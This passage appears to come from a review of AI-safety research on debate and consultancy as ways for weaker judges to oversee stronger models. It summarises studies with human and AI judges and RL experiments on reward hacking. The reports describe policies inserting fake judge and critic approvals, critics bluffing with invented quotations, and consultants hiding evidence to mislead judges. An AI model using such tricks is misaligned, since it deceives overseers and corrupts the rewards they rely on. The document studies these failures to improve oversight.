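In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. Only 14% involved a judge who accepted the consultant's answer without plausible evidence. So most of these judges were persuaded by real but incomplete evidence.

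In one consultancy, the question was why nobody in the town of Cedar Falls had heard of a man called Haron Gorka. In the story, he is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted a post office worker who did not know him, the police, who had not heard of him either, and a line saying that as far as the locals were concerned he did not exist. The first and last quotations, at least, are faithful to the story, and all three are consistent with both answers. The consultant left out a passage in which the visitors describe travelling between the stars for centuries.

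The judge suspected the truth and asked whether Gorka could be an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that the story did not show the townspeople knew of one, which answered a different question. The judge then asked whether Gorka might be a recluse using his real name, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, citing the lack of evidence for an alien.

A judge in this position cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding contrary evidence or there is none. Asking for it doesn't settle the matter, because an honest and a dishonest consultant can both reply that none exists. The student debaters had discovered this too, and Michael and colleagues noted the problem in their feedback sessions. They advised judges to ask for the lines around a quotation, or even for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned.

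Judges did better when the consultant had to prove its own claim. In another of Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the consultant claimed that a senator had reprimanded a man called Conners, and quoted Conners complaining that a colleague had got a senator's secretary drunk. The judge asked twice for a passage in which the senator spoke to Conners, and the consultant eventually admitted that it was inferring the reprimand. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

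An opponent can help the judge by quoting other parts of the source, as happened with one of the students' questions about a story called *The Cool War*. A Russian spy sells arms to some Cubans, and the judge has to decide whether he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own plans. The adviser for the first answer, which is wrong, could quote the spy telling the Cubans that he favours disturbances close to the United States. In the debate, the opponent quoted a later scene in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer. In a separate consultancy session on the same question, the adviser defended the wrong answer and the judge did not reach the right one.

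Even when a debater has an opponent, the judge may not see the passage that would settle the question. In 67% of the debates that the judge got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. One debate was about a story in which two aliens in Tangier tell each other why they have come to Earth. Paul is looking for a source of meat, while the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's words accurately but claimed that Paul had spoken them. Its opponent objected, but kept repeating the same line instead of quoting enough of the conversation to show who was speaking. The judge chose the wrong answer, partly because the software had marked the whole quotation as genuine.

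The quotation tool therefore prevents one kind of deception but still lets advisers omit evidence or misrepresent its context. Even so, AI judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments. They were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. Parrish and colleagues' judges had shown a similar pattern with quotations from both sides, although the difference was small. In all these cases, the advisers' arguments seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one.

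Combining several verdicts can improve accuracy, but for different reasons with human and AI judges. Combining repeated verdicts from the AI judge raised accuracy by four percentage points in debates and lowered it slightly in consultancies. Those verdicts all relied on the same incomplete evidence, so repeating the judgment could not add the missing information. Combining human verdicts raised accuracy in both formats, to as much as 98% in debates. But each human judge had seen a newly written transcript, and the consultant's side was random each time, so a group verdict on a consultancy question could combine people who had heard opposite sides. This gave the group some of the benefits of a debate.

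### Tasks in which the judge sees everything

A hidden story makes the judge dependent on the adviser in a way that many real tasks do not. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three used texts that only the advisers could read. Five had no hidden text and covered college subjects, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and very hard science. The last had questions about images that the judge could also see. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser, and the judges were not people but four language models of different strengths, including Gemini 1.5 Pro.

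Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all the tasks. This suggests that a lone adviser can mislead an AI judge even when the judge has all the information, at least when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this condition probably makes consultancy easy to beat.

The study also compared debate with the judge answering alone. When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but no judge did as well with debate as with the text. On tasks with no hidden text, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, also did better alone, perhaps because it could not follow the arguments well enough to learn from them.

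A judge who can see the whole problem can also resist persuasion by solving it, which may be why the advisers' skill mattered less on these tasks. More persuasive debaters still led to slightly more accurate verdicts when the text was hidden, but there was no clear trend on tasks without a hidden text. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made no significant difference to accuracy in debates. The adviser model, rather than the judge, chose the arguments, so they were less closely tailored to the judge than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. This test covered only debate, so it does not challenge the finding that choosing the most persuasive argument makes a lone consultant more misleading.

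### Consultants who choose their own side

Consultancy with assigned answers can't show whether RLHF produces a misleading adviser. Khan and colleagues used models that had already been through RLHF, and many resisted the role, making concessions that the researchers had to suppress. RLHF may have taught the models to be honest in some respects while also making their sincere mistakes more convincing, and assigning them a role can reveal only part of this.

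Open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its side, can show more about sincere mistakes. To simulate it, Kenton and colleagues asked the adviser model each question directly and kept the existing consultancies in which its assigned side matched its answer. The model was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

The judges believed the consultant about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. They also caught fewer errors than in ordinary consultancy. The researchers suggest this is because a model that chooses its own answer makes mistakes mainly on hard questions, whereas an assigned consultant must also defend wrong answers to easy ones. Ordinary consultancy may therefore understate how misleading a model's real mistakes are, even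 though it greatly overstates how often the model is wrong.

A model trained with these verdicts as its reward would receive about as much reward for a wrong answer as for a right one. Kenton and colleagues warn that such training might reinforce the model's mistakes.

They also added an opponent to argue against the model's chosen answer. The judges then caught many more of the model's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Because the model was usually right, overall accuracy on the tasks with a hidden text was lower than in open consultancy. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would choose open consultancy and accept more of the model's wrong answers.

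## How judges' beliefs and biases affect their verdicts

The reading-comprehension experiments are a poor guide to judges who already have beliefs about the question, because few people have an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story they have never read. People who rate answers about medicine or technology often do have such beliefs, and they may also respond to an answer's style. Three studies of human judges examine these influences. In two of them, judges answered the question before and after hearing the advisers, so the researchers could count how many right answers the judges abandoned. In the third, researchers rewrote one side of a debate to test whether rhetoric would change the verdict.

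### COVID-19 claims and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One such claim is that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 68 judges came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. Half held mainstream scientific views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of them.

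GPT-4o played the advisers and had reference articles to cite. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Debates raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancies lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views improved from 64.2% to 71.1% in debates but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% in consultancies. Sceptical judges improved in both formats, from 62.0% to 69.0% in debates and from 59.3% to 64.3% in consultancies. The 4.7-point difference in their final accuracy between the two formats was not significant.

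Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The published figures imply that sceptics did so in about 10.6% of debates and 14.9% of consultancies.

The two groups were almost equally accurate before they heard any arguments. People's general views of the pandemic evidently had little effect on whether they judged these specific claims correctly, so this study is a weaker test of whether people can overcome prejudice than its subject might suggest.

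Consultancy harmed mainstream judges more than sceptics, perhaps because people who distrust scientific authorities also distrust an AI that cites journal articles. Mainstream judges ended up accepting the answer the consultant argued for 71% of the time when it was wrong and 86% when it was right, compared with 53% and 82% for sceptics. These rates combine results that Rahman and colleagues list separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge. A test of whether the format affected the two groups differently was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so the difference could be due to chance.

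In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges gave way to a consultant who disagreed with them at least as often as they held firm, although the paper suggests that they often resisted. Judges who began with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it, and judges who began with the wrong answer abandoned it 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one.

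Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. The researchers graded judges' stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better.

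### Technologies that few people know about

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose subjects on which people were less likely to have firm opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, and no outside experts checked them. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government held back an existing market by banning the flights, and the false one is that it funded research and concluded they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

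Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates and also acted as the consultant. It had no private source text, so the judges' only disadvantage was knowing less. Across five experiments, 507 people from Prolific each judged one session. About half held the right general belief about their topic.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. If the consultants argued for each side equally often, judges believed the wrong ones about as often as the right ones. Judges' average confidence still rose from 57% to 73% with consultancy, a larger increase than with debate.

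The debate group happened to start below 50%, which gave it more room to improve. The groups' final accuracies differ by about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, which is weak evidence on its own. The changes of mind are more convincing, because judges switched from right to wrong in 22.5% of consultancies but only 4.35% of debates. The table shows switches in both studies as shares of the judges who began right or wrong, calculated from the published figures.

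| Study and format | Accuracy, before → after | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 31% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 44% | 41% |

In both studies, debate corrected judges' wrong initial answers about as often as consultancy did, but judges who began with the right answer were more likely to keep it in a debate. This is because a debate always includes someone defending the right answer, while a consultant arguing for the wrong one is unopposed. Judges who begin with the wrong answer always hear the case for the right one in a debate, but they also hear an opponent attack it. Only about half of consultants argue for the right answer, but nobody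 opposes them, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

An opponent therefore also makes it harder for a truthful adviser to correct a mistake. In the COVID-19 study, consultants arguing for the right answer corrected 75% of the judges who began wrong, compared with 45% for debates. Which format produces more accurate verdicts depends on how often the adviser is right. Taking both groups together, these judges believed 84% of right consultants and 63% of wrong ones. At those rates, consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. Judges would still accept 63% of the consultant's wrong answers, whereas they chose the wrong answer in only 30% of debates. (The calculation assumes that a usually reliable adviser's mistakes are as easy to spot as an assigned consultant's, which Kenton and colleagues' results for open consultancy put in doubt.)

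Judges' prior knowledge can also make oversight look more effective than it is. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes earlier, more optimistic work, in which evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. The judges in the technology study began close to chance, so they had little knowledge of this kind, and their improvement after debates is therefore more encouraging.

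Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim helped people judge a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4% on the new claims, compared with 50.6% on claims people had judged before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, so the result is also consistent with no benefit.

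### Panels of people and panels of AI models

Several judges might make fewer mistakes than one, and Carro and colleagues tried panels of both people and AI models.

The best human result came from combining individual verdicts. After 216 people had judged separately, the researchers sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

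Most of this gain came from the debate, not the voting. In an overlapping sample, individuals who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 67% of the time, so voting could add only a few percentage points. With 72 groups, a difference that small may be chance.

Judges did not become more accurate after discussing a debate with each other. Groups of two to four people read a debate, then chatted online for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. About as many people switched from right to wrong (5.5%) as from wrong to right (4.7%). When one person discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Both changes in accuracy could be due to chance.

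Outnumbered judges who began with the right belief adopted the majority's view more often than those who began with the wrong one, a more worrying finding that comes only from the AI panels. The researchers instructed each AI judge to hold either the right or the wrong general belief about the topic. Panels of three or seven then read a debate and discussed it. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's view. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the right belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

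The pattern reversed when the researchers mixed five different models and gave each judge a different personal background. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the right belief gave way 18.7% of the time, compared with 25.8% for those with the wrong belief. In panels of seven, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was statistically clear only with seven judges.

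This is weak evidence that wrong answers are naturally more persuasive. Carro and colleagues prompted each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if given good enough reasons. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how a model balances those two instructions. An AI judge that "began right" was also playing a role, unlike a person who holds a belief.

The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of single AI judges with no assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude's fall was not statistically significant, but the other two changes were. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so a clever case for the wrong side was more likely to hurt their accuracy than improve it. Knowing the facts may also explain why GPT-4o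 reached 78.5% accuracy in the COVID-19 study when Rahman and colleagues had it imitate individual participants. Without those instructions, it was no more accurate than people.

### Detective debates with one side rewritten

How an argument sounds can also influence a judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) measured this using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Language models wrote both sides and were told they could interpret the evidence as they liked but not invent any. The participants read only the debate, so this study did hide the story from its judges, though both debaters had equal access to it.

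The researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways and left the other side's unchanged. The anchoring versions repeatedly returned to facts from the debater's opening speech. The fallacy versions used faulty reasoning, such as presenting two possibilities as the only ones. The jargon versions used legal or forensic terms that added no substance. The long versions were wordier but also contained an extra supporting reason, so they differed in content as well as style.

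Each kind of rewriting had two versions for each side of each story, which made 64 manipulated debates in addition to the four originals. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they identified the culprit.

Accuracy alone would not reveal the influence of rhetoric, because a trick that helps the truthful side raises accuracy and the same trick lowers it when the other side uses it. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded which side each judge chose, regardless of the truth. Call the first speaker A and the second B. The signed predictor X is 1 if the researchers rewrote A's arguments, −1 if they rewrote B's, and 0 if they rewrote neither. With P(A) as the chance that a judge chooses A, the model is

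$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} \;=\; \alpha + \beta X.$$

Here α measures any general preference for A, and a positive β means that rewriting a side makes judges more likely to choose it. In every story, the researchers rewrote the truthful side as often as the other one, so the strength of the evidence can't produce a positive β by itself.

Judges favoured the manipulated side, the one with the rewritten arguments (β > 0, p = 0.002). In the fitted model, they choose A 69.3% of the time when A has the rewritten arguments and 52.0% when B has them. The average shift towards the manipulated side is half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was significant on its own.

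The raw results are less symmetrical than the model. Judges chose A in 70.8% of the original debates, 66.9% of those with A rewritten and 49.7% of those with B rewritten. Compared with the originals, rewriting A brought it no visible benefit, and the whole effect came from rewriting B. However, only 72 people judged the originals, so the 70.8% could easily be several points too high. The gap between the two rewritten versions is better evidence because about 150 people judged each one.

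Before the human study, Liu and colleagues showed every rewritten debate to six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already persuaded an AI judge, and unselected rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But at least some of what influenced the AI judges also influenced people.

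Only 30% of the people who judged a manipulated debate identified the manipulated side. They chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but it was right about half the time, so their verdicts were no more accurate. Judges answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdict, so some may simply have described the side they had rejected as biased. Self-reported experience with debates or detective stories made no consistent difference either.

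Confidence did not predict accuracy with the detective stories, where people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In the technology study, judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time. Giving confident judges more weight seemed to help a little in that study, but it would probably not have helped with the detective stories.

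Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for speaking first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in only two of the four. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on those two stories and 51% and 29% on the others. Some stories may have been harder than others, and four stories are too few to separate that from an effect of speaking order.

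Overall, about 52% of the judges identified the culprit, hardly better than guessing. The study included no consultancies or judges who worked without a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped or whether the same rhetoric would have been more effective without an opponent.

These findings don't contradict the gains in the other two studies, where the same model argued both sides under the same instructions. The debaters in those studies were therefore roughly equal in rhetorical skill, whereas Liu and colleagues deliberately gave one side an advantage. Debate can improve verdicts on average and still favour the side with the better rhetoric. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects on the verdicts might cancel out, but each debater would still have a reason to use them.

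The judges in all three studies were lay people recruited through Prolific. The advisers followed prompts and had not trained on these judges' verdicts.

### Debaters who argue for what they believe

The case for debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, but a debater that believes its wrong answer isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own view affects how well it argues in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They used 145 questions with no agreed right answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model every question five times, treated its most common answer as its belief, and dropped questions on which rewording changed a model's answer. Four models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

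All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it tended to rate those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The researchers note that lying takes people more effort and often produces more elaborate stories, though they question how far this applies to AI systems.

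The persuasive advantage may have come from the judge instead. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was very consistent on each question regardless of who was arguing, with average agreement between 78% and 86% across the three formats, so it probably had its own views. If the models share many of their beliefs, a debater that defends its own belief will usually be defending the judge's too. The study can't rule this out because it had no human judges and no ground truth.

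The models could also choose which side to defend. When they were given a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, they often argued for the judge's view instead of their own. They rarely switched sides when they were given no information about the judge.

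## Models trained against an AI judge

When the judge is a language model, researchers can watch a policy learn to mislead it. Human studies usually compare a model before and after training, because people's time is expensive, but an AI judge can grade answers throughout training. If the problems have known answers, researchers can leave those answers out of the reward and use them only to check the judge's verdicts and see when it begins to accept more mistakes.

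Tricks that wouldn't work on a person may work on an AI judge, and the judge can't learn from experience if researchers keep it fixed. But in RLHF, the policy also usually trains against a fixed reward model and has no contact with the human raters. These experiments therefore imitate the last step of RLHF quite closely, though they don't test whether answers that work on the AI judge also convince people.

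### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training and solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy began slightly below that level but soon passed it, after which a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

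The judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers collected eight separate verdicts per solution and used the share of approvals as the reward, so six approvals out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. The model being trained could reason privately before writing its solution, but the judge saw only the written solution.

In the single-player setup, the policy wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique before the judge ruled. The critic's reward was one minus the policy's, so it gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. The researchers also trained a policy directly on the true answers, as a rough upper limit on what training could achieve.

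### Scoring the judge with the Matthews correlation

A judge's accuracy can be misleading when most answers are right, because a judge that approves everything will then look good. The researchers instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. Let A be the number of right answers the judge accepts, B the wrong answers it accepts, C the right answers it rejects and D the wrong answers it rejects. Then

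$$\text{MCC} \;=\; \frac{AD - BC}{\sqrt{(A+C)(B+D)(A+B)(C+D)}}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right both early and late in training. Early on, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of (63 × 18 − 12 × 7) / 1,984 ≈ 0.53. Later, the judge accepts nearly everything.

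| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 75% | 81% | 0.53 |
| Late | 67 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 94% | 70% | 0.11 |

Late in training, the judge is still right 70% of the time, but a judge that approved every answer would be right just as often. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows that the judge's verdicts now carry very little information about which answers are correct. The MCC doesn't show which kind of error has increased, because wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers both lower it.

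### Reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked

With a single player, the policy's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge's MCC steadily declined. A developer without the true answers would have seen only the reward, which gave no sign of when to stop training.

The same training run can look helpful or harmful depending on when it ends, so the stopping point also matters when interpreting Wen and colleagues' human study.

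Some of the policy's methods were crude. It began to insert remarks as if from the judge or a critic, although this version had no critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% almost all did. The policy also used authoritative language, took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

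In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The policy assumed that letter 9 was always typed next. The order would then depend only on which of the first seven letters were still in the pile, so it answered 2⁷ = 128.

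But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has started on the pile. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9 instead of one, and the correct total is 704. The policy followed its argument with made-up comments in which a critic found no flaws and a judge called the logic clean. The actual judge retraced the argument, repeated the assumption about letter 9 and accepted the policy's answer of 128.

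The imaginary comments would probably make a person suspicious, but a hurried reader could easily accept the assumption about letter 9.

Two simpler remedies made things worse. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the policy exploited it faster than when it judged one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. This is a bad sign for RLHF, which usually relies on such comparisons, though the experiment was preliminary. Making the policy write short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking.

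### Adding a critic

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with a single player, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% when the policy trained on the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between single-player training and training on the true answers.

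Some of the critiques were good. In one problem, the policy had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers, and it chose a boundary value without checking whether any three positive numbers could produce it. The critic pointed out that none could, and the judge rejected the answer.

The reported 99.9% probability that debate was better overstates the certainty of its two-point gain in peak accuracy. The calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes the probability too high. They also pooled only three single-player runs and four debate runs, and trained on the true answers in only one run.

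The debate runs also learned more slowly, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable and used only half of each batch to train the policy to write solutions. Slower learning could delay hacking even if the critic had no effect. However, when the researchers matched policies and critics from different stages of training, neither side seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run, so slow learning probably isn't the whole explanation.

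Instructions mattered much less than the reward. The researchers told some policies to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, but training soon overrode those instructions. These policies reached about the same peak accuracy as policies with ordinary instructions, with or without a critic. At first, solving the problem was an easier way to convince the judge than hiding a mistake. This suggests treating consultancy experiments with some caution, because a model prompted to defend a wrong answer may stop following the prompt during training and still end up misleading the judge in other ways.

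### The critic learned to win unfairly

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it received no reward when the judge approved one. It learned to point out steps the policy had skipped, but also to quibble about ambiguous wording. Instructing it to make the strongest case against the solution instead led to the same behaviour.

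In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers add that the policy's accuracy collapsed. So they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. They think critics trained this way will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A drawback of the limits is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

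The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic switched mostly to bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and used bold text and capitals for emphasis.

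Even so, the weakened judge did better with this critic than without one. Letting the policy reply helped further, bringing the policy's accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The policy argued poorly too, resorting to capital letters and accusations. Replies made no difference with the stronger judge, whose performance had held up without them.

The researchers can tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because a developer would deploy only the policy that writes the first answer. On this view, even an unfair critique is useful if it helps the policy learn to write better solutions. That is a reasonable goal for training, but it gives people who have to read the critiques no reason to trust them.

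*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), with a less encouraging result for the judge. The policy became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected right answers. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn.

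The formula for the trained policy in the first section partly explains how the policy could keep improving as its judge got worse. Only differences in reward between answers to the same question affect the odds, so lowering all their rewards by the same amount does not change the policy. A critic that makes the judge harsher towards all answers may therefore still leave right ones with a small advantage, which the policy can learn from.

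The two experiments also differed in difficulty. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model had nearly mastered the problems before training, and the DeepMind researchers think this is why that team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind problems left more room for improvement in both solving and criticism. Word limits may also matter, but no experiment has varied difficulty and word limits separately.

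### A critic helps only a judge who checks

A critic helps the judge only if it recognises mistakes that the judge would miss. Elasky and colleagues tested this without any training, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem. In consultancy, a stronger model chose its own answer and defended it. Debate added a critic that could agree or disagree.

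They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of answers in that class that the judge identifies with how often the judge is correct when it assigns an answer to that class. A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything.

| Solver and critic / judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, consultancy → debate |
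| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, programs | +14.0 points | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 points | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, programs | +1.4 points (not significant) | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, programs | −0.2 points (not significant) | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

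The shares of wrong answers accepted are estimates from the published error counts, assuming the solver was wrong equally often in both formats. They correspond to the false positive rate in the human studies.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic classified answers better than the judge did on its own, but it had no real advantage in the other two. Judges in the first three pairs usually worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The judges in the other two pairs did this much less often once they had a critic's response, and tended to repeat the critic's or the solver's opinion.

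One program was supposed to build a tree from n points so that the sizes of its branches added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge traced the program through the problem's examples and one trivial case, then approved it. When a critic was added, it flagged that the program did not enforce the minimum possible total of 2n − 1. The judge then traced the program through a new test of its own and found the error.

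With the gpt-oss pair, a critic correctly warned that another program failed when its input was zero. The judge dismissed the warning by describing a line of code that handled this case, but the program contained no such line.

The judge usually made more errors by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Across the five pairs and four formats, accepted wrong answers made up at least 70% of its errors in 14 of 20 combinations. Training on those verdicts would reward wrong answers much more often than it would fail to reward right ones.

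Critics also made up objections, rejecting correct answers in at most 1.7% of puzzles but in 3% to 10.7% of programming problems. Many of the false objections to programs relied on incorrect traces of the code, which look convincing to a judge that can't run it.

Elasky and colleagues present their condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. A language model also decided whether a judge had checked an answer, and no person verified those labels. With the larger Qwen model as judge, the gain from a critic on the programming problems fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because that judge made fewer mistakes without help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later post that adds mathematics problems, reports that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

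### Whether tricks learned on one judge work on another

A policy that learns only the quirks of one judge may not persuade anyone else of its wrong answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University, describes an early test of this. In 2024 they trained Llama-3-8B as a debater and as a consultant on QuALITY questions. They hid the story from the judge, a GPT-4 Turbo model further trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without that training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time.

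Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Consultancy training didn't noticeably change the judge's accuracy, but the judge believed the consultant about 50% of the time, up from 36%. Half the consultants were wrong, so with accuracy unchanged, the judge must also have believed wrong consultants about 14 percentage points more often.

After training, the consultant quoted the story less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The debater quoted almost twice as many words as before. Arnesen and colleagues then had an untrained GPT-4o judge the speeches. For debaters at different stages of training, success with GPT-4o and success with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge it had trained with.

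*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports more transfer. A Gemma-3-12B model trained on its own verdicts about answers to school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers it approved rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 24%. In the other two runs, approval fell slightly. A different model, Qwen3-4B, also judged the answers from three of the five runs. Approval had risen in two of those three, and in these two Qwen3-4B's false positive rate rose from 34.5% to more than 61%.

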